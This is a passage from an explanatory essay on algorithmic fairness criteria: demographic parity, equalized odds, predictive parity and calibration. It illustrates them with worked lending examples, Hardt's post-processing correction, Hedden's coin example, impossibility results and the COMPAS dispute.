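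The 30% loss is not a forecast for a real bank, because the study counted people as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account. At the usual cutoff for good loan terms, 18% of people fell that far behind, while about 2% of new loans went bad. The study used the broader measure because it shows the difference between the criteria more clearly.

### Decisions without a record of the right answer

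Because demographic parity needs no labels, an auditor can check it on the day the lender makes its decisions. This is the main practical reason the criterion is popular.

Bargh and colleagues give an example from the Netherlands, where the government checks whether students who receive grants are entitled to them. The education agency learns whether students are entitled only for those it checks. In 2024, the organisation Algorithm Audit studied this process for the agency by comparing each group's share of the students selected with its share of the population. This comparison tests demographic parity, using the formula for shares above, but here being selected is the unwelcome outcome. If a group made up 20% of grant holders and 40% of those selected, the agency would be checking its members at twice the average rate. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires the same comparison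 in its framework for judging risk profiles.

A study that compares only selection rates can't show how errors are distributed between groups. In one version of Bargh and colleagues' imaginary mortgage bank, the bank shortlists 30% of experienced workers and 30% of young workers, so it satisfies parity. But among people who would not repay on time, it shortlists 10% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones. In another version, the error rates are identical and the selection rates are 43% and 34%. An investigator who had only the selection rates would clear the first bank and question the second. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend looking for evidence of unequal base rates before drawing conclusions from the result. This is sound advice, but it may be hard to follow where nobody knows the labels.

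Another argument for ignoring the label is that it may be someone's earlier judgment. Foulds and Pan describe a program that St George's, a London medical school, developed around 1980 to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with those of the school's selection panel. By copying the panel, they also made women and members of racial minorities less likely to get an interview. An auditor who took the panel's choices as the true label would have found the program very accurate. Comparing interview rates by sex and race would have revealed the gap, though not its cause.

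Demographic parity can be checked even when there is no true label. When the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to assign grades that matched each school's past results. Wachter and colleagues recount in their later paper on bias preservation that this capped the marks of strong pupils at schools that had done badly before, and that Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils were more likely to attend such schools. Without exam results, nobody could check the grades for accuracy, but it was still possible to compare them across groups. However, demographic parity assumes that the groups should have had equal results.

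### Interviews and career advice

That assumption is easier to defend for some goods than for others. Weerts and colleagues distinguish decisions by whether the favourable outcome helps everyone who receives it. In their hiring example, a company can interview only a limited number of applicants, all of whom are qualified enough to benefit from an interview. Those who are interviewed but not hired lose only a little time. Weerts and colleagues think there is a case for interviewing the same share of each group if the groups started with equal potential and unjust circumstances, such as worse schools, explain the difference in their CVs.

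Without their condition about potential, an unequal distribution of interviews might reflect a difference that the applicants chose, and the argument would need another reason for equal shares. They also point out that an interview is one step among many, so an employer that equalizes invitations and then hires as before has done little for the group it meant to help.

In other decisions the outcomes have no obvious ranking, so the idea of a deserving applicant hardly applies. Foulds and Pan found that a career-advice system trained on social media data tended to recommend computer science and management to boys, and nursing, homemaking and customer service to girls. Nursing is no worse a recommendation than computer science for someone who wants to be a nurse, but the pattern is harmful because it may teach girls what other people expect of them. The careers that men and women have actually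 entered would be a poor standard for correcting it. Foulds and Pan instead adjusted the recommendations towards parity, which reduced the stereotyping.

### Perfect decisions that fail the test

Critics put the most emphasis on Hardt's complaint that parity rules out even a perfect predictor. In a blog post that Foulds and Pan quote, he accepts that parity has some reasonable uses but calls any paper that adopts it as a general measure "fundamentally flawed".

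Foulds and Pan answer that the loss of accuracy is deliberate. Someone who imposes strict parity believes that the gap in the labels comes mainly from unfair treatment, in which case a predictor that reproduced the labels perfectly would reproduce the unfairness. Where that belief is doubtful, they recommend making the selection rates as equal as possible while keeping, say, 95% of the original accuracy.

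For the perfect lender, this compromise allows 100 mistakes among 2,000 applicants. Each mistake can narrow the gap between the groups' selection rates by a tenth of a percentage point, so the gap can shrink from 30 points to 20. For example, the lender might approve 550 people in group 1 and 350 in group 2. This closes a third of the gap with a third of the mistakes that full parity would require, but the ratio of selection rates is 64%, which still fails the four-fifths rule. The compromise limits the harm from being wrong about the labels, but it can't satisfy people who are sure the gap is unjust or sure it isn't.

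They also argue that an organisation unsure whether a gap is fair should lean towards parity if an unfair gap is at least as likely as a fair one and nobody has evidence of a legitimate cause. They reason that leaving an unfair gap in place harms the disadvantaged group, while removing a fair one harms the advantaged group, which can usually bear it better.

This works well for interviews but not for loans, where the first step is false. If the gap in repayment is real, the 450-approval policy harms 150 people in group 1, who miss out on a loan, and 150 in group 2, who take on a debt they will fail to repay.

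### A careful choice in one group and a lottery in the other

Demographic parity constrains what share of each group a lender selects, but not which people. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could select qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other and still satisfy parity. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on the second group, because its score may then be no better than chance there.

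Suppose the lender picks 450 good payers from group 1 but draws 450 people at random from group 2. About 135 of the people drawn from group 2 will repay and 315 will default, while about 165 good payers in that group get no loan. Both selection rates are 45%, the same as when the lender chose carefully. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in their 2012 paper on individual fairness, described a malicious version in which a decision maker deliberately picks unqualified people from a group to build up a record against it, such as the 70% default rate here.

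Foulds and Pan reply that developers can avoid satisfying parity in harmful ways. They argue that no single metric can catch every kind of bad behaviour, and that a developer who notices a problem can add another constraint. They also expect most people who adopt parity to act in good faith. This is fair advice for a developer who has labels, but it is much less useful to an outside auditor who chose parity because she had none, since the careful lender and the one that draws lots give her identical selection rates.

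Parity between broad groups can also conceal unequal treatment within them. If equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply for loans, and a lender approves all the Black men and white women but nobody else, it approves 50% of each race and 50% of each sex. An auditor can still detect this using demographic parity by comparing selection rates across all four combinations, as New York City's audits do. This comparison requires no true labels, only enough people in each combination to make the rates meaningful.

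### Loans that people cannot repay

In the 450-approval policy, all 150 extra loans in group 2 go to people who will default, because the 300 good payers already had loans. Weerts and colleagues treat lending as a case where the value of the decision depends on the true label, because a loan helps a borrower who can repay it and harms one who can't. On this view, equal shares of loans don't give the groups equal benefit.

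In their medical example, poor access to good food puts one group at higher risk of a deadly disease, and doctors offer a preventive treatment with severe side effects to those they expect to fall ill. Demographic parity would require doctors to treat fewer people in the higher-risk group, or more people in the other group who don't need the treatment. The first option would withhold treatment from people harmed by the injustice that parity is meant to correct.

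Defenders of parity can accept this and restrict the criterion to suitable cases. Hertweck and Heitz would enforce it only where unjust circumstances caused the differences between groups and where the intervention does not harm the group that is already worse off. The second condition excludes the 150 bad loans but not the policy of 300 approvals per group, which leaves group 2 where it was and takes 300 loans from creditworthy people in group 1. A defender needs another reason to reject that policy, such as a requirement that somebody in group 2 should gain.

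## Equalized odds: comparing error rates

Demographic parity counts a loan to someone who will default the same as a loan to someone who will repay. Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria in 2016 that avoid this. Both compare the two groups' approval rates among people who will repay, and the stricter one, equalized odds, also compares their approval rates among people who will default.

### The two definitions

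Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity is less strict and requires only equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues think of Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, so in lending, equal opportunity protects people who would repay but does not constrain how the lender treats people who would default.

Equalized odds also applies to scores. If a score is independent of group among people with the same label, every threshold on that score satisfies equalized odds, so the lender can change its threshold without checking again.

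Much of the debate concerns criminal courts, where a "positive" is usually an unfavorable prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A false positive may therefore mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended. ProPublica's 2016 complaint about COMPAS, an American risk-scoring tool, concerned this kind of error. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and the person wronged is the false negative, someone who would have repaid but was refused a loan. Equal false positive rates in court therefore protect the same sort of person as equal true positive rates in lending.

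Hardt and colleagues wanted a perfect lender to pass partly because they saw nothing discriminatory in its decisions. They also wanted a lender to become fairer as it became more accurate. As a lender's score approaches perfection, both groups' true positive rates approach 100% and their false positive rates approach 0%, so improving the score, which the lender already wants to do, brings it closer to passing. The criterion also rules out the shortcut of marking down everyone in group 2 because the group repays less often. A lender that does this will fail because it will refuse more of that group's good payers.

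### The lender with equal error rates

Suppose the lender has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 480 | 240 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 140 |
| Refused, would repay | 120 | 60 |
| Refused, would default | 320 | 560 |
| Total approved | 560 | 380 |

The lender makes 200 mistakes in each group. In group 1 most of them are refusals of people who would have repaid, and in group 2 most are loans to people who default. Precision is 86% in group 1 and 63% in group 2, so the lender fails predictive parity. A later section explains why equalized odds and predictive parity conflict.

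The selection rates differ by 18 points, as in the earlier comparison of policies. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) shows that any lender that satisfies equalized odds, beats chance and still makes some mistakes will have a smaller gap than the perfect lender, but will still have one.

Better predictions widen the gap in approval rates, which is a problem for anyone who adopts equalized odds to narrow it. If the lender improves to approving 90% of good payers and 10% of those who would default, the gap grows from 18 points to 24. Group 2 is arguably still better off, since 30 more of its good payers get loans and 70 fewer of its members take on debts they can't repay.

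Real error rates rarely match exactly, and McNamara also covers approximate equality. If each group's rates stay within 5% of the overall rates, so that true positive rates are between 76% and 84% and false positive rates are between 19% and 21%, the selection gap must be between about 13 and 23 percentage points.

### Correcting a classifier

Most trained classifiers fail equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues' correction changes some of the model's decisions without changing the model itself. To apply it, the lender needs each applicant's group and original decision, and the classifier's error rates in each group.

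If a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in group 1, and rates of 0.2 and 0.7 in group 2, it performs worse for group 2 by both measures.

The lender first works out which pairs of rates it could reach in each group. In group 1, keeping every decision gives (0.1, 0.8), refusing everyone gives (0, 0), approving everyone gives (1, 1), and reversing every decision gives (0.9, 0.2). By choosing among these policies at random, the lender can reach any point in the four-sided figure with those corners. For example, if it tosses a coin for each applicant and keeps its original decision on heads but refuses on tails, it gets (0.05, 0.4).

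The corresponding figure for group 2 has corners at (0, 0), (0.2, 0.7), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.3). Equalized odds requires the same point in both groups, so the lender can only use points in the overlap. Here group 2's figure lies inside group 1's, so the overlap is every point the lender can reach in group 2.

Next, the lender picks the point in the overlap where its mistakes cost least. This is a linear program in four variables, because the lender chooses two probabilities for each group, one of approving the people it first approved and one of approving the people it first refused. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best point is (0.2, 0.7), and group 2's decisions don't change.

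That leaves the two probabilities for group 1. Let p be the chance that an original approval stands and q the chance that a refusal becomes an approval. Then

0.8p + 0.2q = 0.7

0.1p + 0.9q = 0.2

The solution is p ≈ 0.843 and q ≈ 0.129. The lender therefore reverses about 15.7% of group 1's approvals and 12.9% of its refusals, choosing the people at random.

| Group 1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
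| Approved, would repay | 480 | 420 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 80 |
| Refused, would repay | 120 | 180 |
| Refused, would default | 360 | 320 |
| Mistakes | 160 | 260 |

A lender with scores can also adjust each group's threshold. Each threshold gives a pair of error rates, and the pairs for all thresholds form the group's ROC curve. If the two groups' curves cross at a useful point, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Otherwise the lender uses two thresholds in at least one group, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one and deciding by lottery for the people in between. Equal opportunity requires matching only one rate, so it doesn't need the lottery when scores vary smoothly.

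### Levelling down

After the correction, 60 fewer good payers in group 1 get loans, and the group receives 40 more bad loans. The correction does nothing for group 2, whose good payers still face a 30% chance of refusal. Weerts and colleagues point out that this is a general limit of the method. Changing thresholds or drawing lots can't make a score more informative about anyone, so when the classifier is worse for one group, the only way to equalize error rates is to make it worse for the other.

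The costs of the two kinds of mistake can make the result more extreme. In Hardt and colleagues' credit study, a bad loan cost about 4.6 times as much as refusing a good payer. With those costs and no fairness constraint, the lender would keep its decisions in group 1 and refuse everyone in group 2, where the classifier is too inaccurate for lending to be profitable. Under equalized odds, the cheapest point in the overlap is (0, 0), so the lender refuses all 2,000 applicants.

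The effect was similar but milder with the real credit scores. The lender made 80.2% of its maximum profit under equalized odds, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity. The scores predicted default less accurately for the minority groups than for white borrowers, so the lender had to classify everyone about as inaccurately as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. It also lent more cautiously, which made loans slightly harder to get for good payers of every race.

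Levelling down, which equalizes error rates by making predictions worse for one group, is easier to defend when places are limited. If a company can interview only 50 people, each qualified applicant it wrongly rejects from one group frees a place for someone in the other, and Weerts and colleagues accept that past injustice might justify this exchange. They see no such argument in medicine, where misdiagnosing patients in one group does not help patients in the other.

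Another objection to the lottery is that two people from the same group with identical applications can get different answers, and the lender can give neither of them a reason. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls randomizing a classifier's predictions "intuitively disturbing". The version with two thresholds is better because it confines the lottery to borderline scores, but as Weerts and colleagues note, nothing limits how far apart the thresholds may be. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) proposes making the chance of approval change smoothly with the score, so that people with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances. This removes the sudden jumps, but approval still depends partly on luck.

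Equal opportunity reduces the damage because the lender in the example could satisfy it by reversing 12.5% of group 1's approvals at random and leaving all the refusals alone. It would then make 445 mistakes across both groups instead of 490, though 60 good payers in group 1 would still lose their loans.

Hardt and colleagues say that a developer should first invest in better features and more data, and apply the correction only when that is no longer an option. This is sound advice, because even with random refusals in group 1, the classifier would still recognize only 70% of the good payers in group 2.

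### Reasons to equalize error rates

The moral argument for equalized odds compares two applicants, one from each group, who would both repay. They are equally deserving by the lender's own standard, since it wants borrowers who repay. But if it refuses 20% of such applicants in the first group and 30% in the second, the second applicant runs a greater risk of being wrongly refused.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives lenders more reason to classify small groups accurately. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to study a small group, so it fails to recognize the group's good payers. Suppose group 2 had only 50 applicants, with the same base rate as before. If an unconstrained lender paid for data that raised the classifier's performance to group 1's level, it would avoid five mistakes. Under equalized odds it would avoid 105, because it would no longer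 have to make 100 extra mistakes in group 1 to match the groups' error rates. Equal opportunity creates a milder incentive. The lender can meet it by approving more defaulters in the group it classifies poorly, but it bears the cost of those loans until it learns to tell applicants apart.

The incentive exists only if the lender gains by staying in the market. When defaults are costly, as above, the lender may find it cheaper to refuse everyone than to buy data. A regulator who relies on this argument would have to watch for lenders leaving the market.

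The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* surveys several philosophical accounts of why unequal error rates might be unfair, not all of which support equalized odds.

David Gray Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a prosperous neighborhood. A poor applicant who would repay a loan looks, on paper, much like neighbors who wouldn't, and she can't easily show the difference. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". It explains why a lender can wrong applicants who would repay, even when it uses accurate statistics and treats every address the same way.

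Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could make it more accurate for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged one. They are especially concerned with gaps that result from past injustice, because an organisation that accepts such a model reinforces the injustice. Their principle does not seem to support the correction above, which leaves the worse-off group's predictions unchanged.

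Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group. They look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives because they think it shows how a decision maker weighs one mistake against the other. They treat a difference in this ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman uses the same kind of ratio but stresses that it is only suggestive, because base rates affect it too. For example, the lender with equal error rates makes two bad loans for every three wrongful refusals in group 1, and seven for every three in group 2. Its true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, so the difference in the ratio comes entirely from the base rates. An auditor would need other evidence to conclude that the lender cared less about wrongful refusals in group 1.

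Robert Long agrees that the harm done by mistakes matters, but in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) he argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long holds that fairness requires giving equal weight to each group's risk of error and the harm that errors do, so the decision maker should use a different threshold for a group if mistakes harm it more.

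Under a standard formula that Weerts and colleagues quote, if correct decisions cost nothing, a lender's best approval threshold is the cost of a bad loan divided by the combined cost of a bad loan and a wrongful refusal. With costs of 82 and 18, the lender should approve anyone with at least an 82% chance of repaying. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm in group 2 because other lenders are prejudiced against its members, the threshold for that group falls to 82/(82 + 36), or about 69%. Thresholds chosen this way might move the groups' error rates closer together or further apart.

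The harm also depends on how the prediction is used. In *Just Machines*, Castro imagines a court that offers free anger management counseling to defendants at high risk of violence. More men than women reoffend, so an accurate but imperfect system will wrongly flag a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. The men can decline the offer, and Castro sees nothing unfair in it. If the court used the predictions to deny bail instead, it could equalize the false positive rates by flagging women at lower levels of risk. Castro calls that system deeply unfair, since some women would go to jail to make up for the conduct of men. Equal false positive rates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, although Castro still thinks a gap can be a useful warning sign.

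### One threshold and two populations

Castro's court has unequal error rates even though it applies one standard to everyone. The legal scholar Ian Ayres identified the underlying problem in 2002, and the computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel later brought it into the debate about algorithms under the name "infra-marginality". *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) sums up their view that a fair procedure treats marginal cases alike, so that the least promising applicants it accepts from each group are equally promising. Error rates also depend on the applicants who are not marginal.

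For example, the earlier lender that approves only the upper income band applies the same standard to both groups. Its true positive rate is 93% for group 1 and 47% for the other group, and its false positive rates are 60% and 9%, because far more of group 1 is in the upper band.

Error rates can change even when a lender's decisions about its existing applicants don't. The lender in the earlier example satisfies equalized odds, with a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. If it runs an advertisement that attracts another 1,000 applicants from group 2, all of whom would certainly default, and refuses them all, it still makes 140 bad loans in that group. But 1,700 people in the group would now default instead of 700, so the false positive rate drops to about 8%. The lender now fails equalized odds because of applicants who were easy to judge. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood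 Ratios* lists this sensitivity to people far from the threshold among the known defects of error rates.

This is a strong objection to treating a gap in error rates as unfair in itself. It is weaker against Grant, whose complaint is about why so few of group 2's good payers look like good payers. Being in a low-income band does not make the 53% of them whom the income-band lender refuses any less creditworthy. They might argue that the lender should have looked at something other than income.

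We can't tell from error rates alone whether that reply succeeds, as Hardt and colleagues show with two invented cases. In the first, a lender has a financial record that is linked to group only through repayment, and it improves its predictions by adding a feature that reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. This lender appears to be profiling its applicants. In the second, the lender uses income, which differs between the groups but is the only thing that the chance of repaying depends on.

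Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the most accurate score has exactly the same joint distribution with labels and groups in both cases. Both scores therefore fail equalized odds to the same degree, and no test based on decisions, labels and groups can tell the lenders apart. To pass, the second lender would have to adjust its income-based score by group, which they describe as a form of "corrective discrimination". They conclude that a violation calls for further scrutiny but doesn't prove unfairness.

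### People, coins and two rooms

Hedden extends the argument with an example in which the base rates are equal. Each person receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

| | Room A | Room B |
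|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrongly predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrongly predicted tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Hedden supposes that the coins land in exact proportion to their labels, so that, for example, 9 of the twelve coins labeled 0.75 come up heads. The false positive rates in the two rooms are 30% and 40%, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The algorithm never considers the room, it uses the only relevant information, and no other method could be expected to do better. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair and that equal error rates therefore can't be necessary for fairness. The example violates all of the eleven criteria he tests except calibration within groups.

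The gap arises because the chance of heads is closer to 0.5 for room B's coins, which makes them harder to predict. Hardt and colleagues' correction would equalize the error rates by reversing about 37% of the heads predictions and 30% of the tails predictions in room A. This would raise the number of mistakes in room A from four to eight without benefiting anyone in room B.

Hedden argues that payoffs could be attached to the coin-toss predictions without making them unfair, which answers the objection that such predictions harm no one. The argument also applies to any calibrated prediction about real people, such as whether they will default, if those people are assigned to two rooms at random. The algorithm's error rates may differ between the rooms, but it doesn't treat anyone worse for being in room B, even though injustice may have shaped people's incomes and records.

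Hedden distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the justice of what people do with it. If accurate predictions lead to unjust results, he thinks the remedy may be different thresholds for action, reparations, or tax changes. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), Hinsch likewise separates procedural fairness from distributive justice.

### Replies to Hedden

Some defenders of error rates can accept the whole example. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, and Hellman claims only that. Babic and Johnson King would find three false positives to one false negative in room A and four to four in room B, which would give them a reason to investigate. They would then learn that the algorithm reads only the labels on the coins, and they would drop their suspicion.

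Other critics object that rooms are not like races, because nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and being there didn't affect anyone's coin. Lazar and Stone argue that background injustice can give people reasons to care about differences in accuracy that don't apply "in every logically possible world". A counterexample from an imaginary world doesn't refute those reasons. This is a good defense of their own principle, but it gives up the claim that equal error rates are always necessary, which Hedden set out to refute. His critics must also show, in each case, that past injustice explains the gap.

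Hedden keeps calibration as a criterion because it makes a score mean the same thing for every group. Lily Hu criticizes this criterion in a 2025 reply, arguing that unless a score is perfectly accurate, it can be calibrated for a particular pair of groups but not for every possible group that the same people belong to. Suppose 70% of the upper income band repays in both groups, but 80% of those with permanent jobs repay and 60% of those on temporary contracts do. A score of 70% is then calibrated by group but miscalibrated by type of job. Hedden can respond that his criterion covers only the relevant groups, which may well exclude types of contract. He would then need to explain which groups are relevant, and his example doesn't do so because it assigns people to rooms arbitrarily. Hu's argument doesn't support equal error rates either, since they too can match for one pair of groups and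 differ for another.

Beigang (2023) instead proposes matching people who are alike in every respect except group membership, then testing both equalized odds and predictive parity on the matched pairs. If applicants are matched by income band, the upper-band lender passes equalized odds, because it approves all of the upper band and none of the lower in both groups. Matching removes the effect of different risk distributions, but it brings back the dispute over conditioning on income, since a difference in income may itself be part of the injustice. Matching would be impossible in Hedden's rooms, because no two people from different rooms have the same coin.

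A defender can also question whether the result of the coin toss should be the true label in the rooms example. Before the toss, nothing about a person with a 0.6 coin makes her a "heads person". If the true label is instead whether the coin favors heads, the algorithm classifies all 40 people correctly and satisfies equalized odds. For loans, the equivalent label would be whether an applicant was a good risk when she applied, whether or not she later repaid. That may be closer to what a fair lender should judge, but it makes equalized odds much less practical, because lenders have records of who repaid but not of who was a good risk.

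## What unequal base rates make impossible, and at what cost

In Hedden's two rooms the base rates are equal, so perfect predictions would satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. When base rates differ, no decision rule can satisfy all three. The proofs hold even when the labels are correct, so we assume from here on that they are, and that 600 people in group 1 and 300 in group 2 would repay.

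### Equal selection rates with equal error rates

As shown earlier, if a lender satisfies equalized odds, so that both groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR), then

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Group 1's selection rate is 0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR, and group 2's is 0.3 × TPR + 0.7 × FPR, so the gap between them is 0.3 × (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

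To satisfy demographic parity as well, the lender needs this product to be zero. Either the base rates must be equal, or TPR must equal FPR, which means that the lender approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues prove the same result and show that the selection rate must then equal TPR and FPR too. A lender that approved 45% of each group would have to approve 45% of the people who would repay and 45% of those who would default, which is no more accurate than choosing at random. It would make 990 mistakes among its 2,000 applicants.

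Equal opportunity is easier to combine with demographic parity than equalized odds is, because it doesn't constrain the false positive rate. The lender could approve 80% of good payers and 56% of all applicants in both groups. In group 2, that means 240 good loans and 320 bad ones, compared with 140 bad ones under equalized odds. The false positive rate is 20% in group 1 and 46% in group 2, so people who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan if they belong to group 2.

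Bargh and colleagues work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security but don't write on its behalf. They advise checking for unequal base rates before enforcing or relying on demographic parity. They aim this advice at legal frameworks such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework, which doesn't explicitly mention error rates. They also want authorities to check base rates among the people to whom they apply a model, not just in the data used to train and test it. They consider demographic parity irrelevant to decisions such as court judgments, where only equal error rates may matter. An authority that needs both demographic parity and equal error rates has to select people at random, unless society first removes the difference in base rates.

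Random selection would ruin a lender, but it is realistic for checking Dutch student grants. Random checks would also give the education agency the labels it needs to estimate base rates, though they would uncover fewer wrongful grants than the same number of well-targeted checks.

### Predictive parity and calibration

A loan officer with a list of approved applicants wants to know what share of them will repay, and predictive parity equalizes that share across groups. Under calibration within groups, a score of 70% means a 70% repayment rate in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason to want calibration. If the same score meant different repayment rates in different groups, anyone who used it would have an incentive to treat the groups differently.

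Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a slightly weaker definition, which requires that people with a given score repay at the same rate in both groups, but not that the score equal that rate. She notes that educational and psychological testers widely accept this standard.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity once the lender applies a threshold. Suppose the lender approves 400 people in each group, each with a score of 90% or 60%. In group 1, 300 of them have the higher score, so 330 repay. In group 2, only 100 have the higher score, so 270 repay. Precision is 82.5% in group 1 and 67.5% in group 2, even though people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups.

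Chouldechova's main result is an identity that links precision to error rates. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × TPR of all applicants and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. With V for precision, the ratio of bad loans to good ones is

(1 − V) / V = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × TPR

The lender with equal error rates has a precision of 85.7% in group 1 (480 out of 560) and 63.2% in group 2 (240 out of 380). The identity returns the right false positive rate for both:

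- Group 1: 0.6/0.4 × 80/480 × 0.8 = 0.2
- Group 2: 0.3/0.7 × 140/240 × 0.8 = 0.2

The first fraction is the odds of repayment, which are 1.5 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 2. If both groups had the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates would have to differ by the same factor as these odds, 3.5. To raise group 2's precision to 85.7% while still approving 80% of its good payers, the lender would have to cut the group's bad loans from 140 to 40. The false positive rates would then be 20% in group 1 and 5.7% in group 2.

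The argument fails in one case, when precision is 100%, because the factor (1 − V)/V is then zero. Suppose the lender can identify half of the good payers in each group with certainty and approves only them. Its true positive rate is 50%, its false positive rate is 0% and its precision is 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and the version of predictive parity that covers only approved applicants. But it still refuses half of the good payers, and it violates the two-sided version, because 43% of the people it refuses in group 1 would have repaid, compared with 18% in group 2.

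The two-sided version leaves no such gap. As shown earlier, it implies that the gap in base rates is (r₁ − r₀) times the gap in selection rates, where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of approved and refused applicants who would repay. Substituting the formula for equalized odds gives

gap in base rates = (r₁ − r₀) × (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

If the base rates differ, the two brackets must multiply to 1. Neither can exceed 1 in absolute value, so both are 1 or both are −1. The lender's decisions are therefore either all correct or all wrong.

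### The same conflict in scores

Many decision makers receive a score and choose their own threshold, so Kleinberg and colleagues prove a result about the scores themselves. Their first condition is calibration within groups. The other two generalize equal error rates by requiring that good payers have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default do too. They show that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible.

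A few lines of algebra show why. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who repay, so the average score equals the base rate. Let a be the average score of good payers and b the average score of people who would default. Then

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

If a and b are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for both p = 0.6 and p = 0.3. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so every good payer has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

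An imperfect score gives each applicant the repayment rate of people with similar records. The earlier income-band score, 70% for the upper band and 20% for the lower, is calibrated in both groups. But good payers have an average score of 67% in group 1 and only 43% in group 2, because a larger share of group 2's good payers are in the lower band, where most people default. For people who would default, the averages are 50% and 24%. Perfect prediction removes the problem because nobody's score then depends on how similar people behave. With equal base rates, the lender could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score wouldn't help it distinguish good payers from people who would default.

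Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their results hold however someone arrives at the scores, so a human judge who estimates risks faces the same limits. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition to give up.

### The dispute over COMPAS

These proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, ProPublica published a study of more than 7,000 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, police arrested 61% of those predicted to reoffend within the next two years. COMPAS was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different ways.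 Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than their Black counterparts to be labeled low-risk.

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, is the company that made COMPAS. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the different base rates of reoffending. The company's own analysis tested for predictive parity and found that COMPAS satisfied it. Other critics of ProPublica tested for calibration, which COMPAS also satisfied.

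Chouldechova checked all of these measures on ProPublica's data, using 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. The recorded rates of reoffending within two years were 51% and 39%. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity when "high risk" meant a score above 4 or any higher cutoff. Its error rates were unequal at every cutoff, and the imbalance was still large at 7, which some critics preferred to ProPublica's cutoff of 4. Both sides had therefore reported their own measure correctly.

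The identity shows how much of the imbalance follows from the base rates. A "positive" is now a high-risk label, and the odds of reoffending are 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If COMPAS had equal precision and flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was closer to 2, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

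So a tool with equal precision had to have some imbalance in its error rates, but not necessarily this one. It could in principle have had equal false positive rates and missed more of the Black reoffenders. Northpointe's reply shows that the company could not have met both ProPublica's standard and its own, but not that its own was the right one to keep.

The figures of 51% and 39% are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that when people's two-year follow-up was incomplete, ProPublica kept those who had reoffended but dropped those who had not, which inflates the share of reoffenders in the data. The conflict remains as long as the two rates differ.

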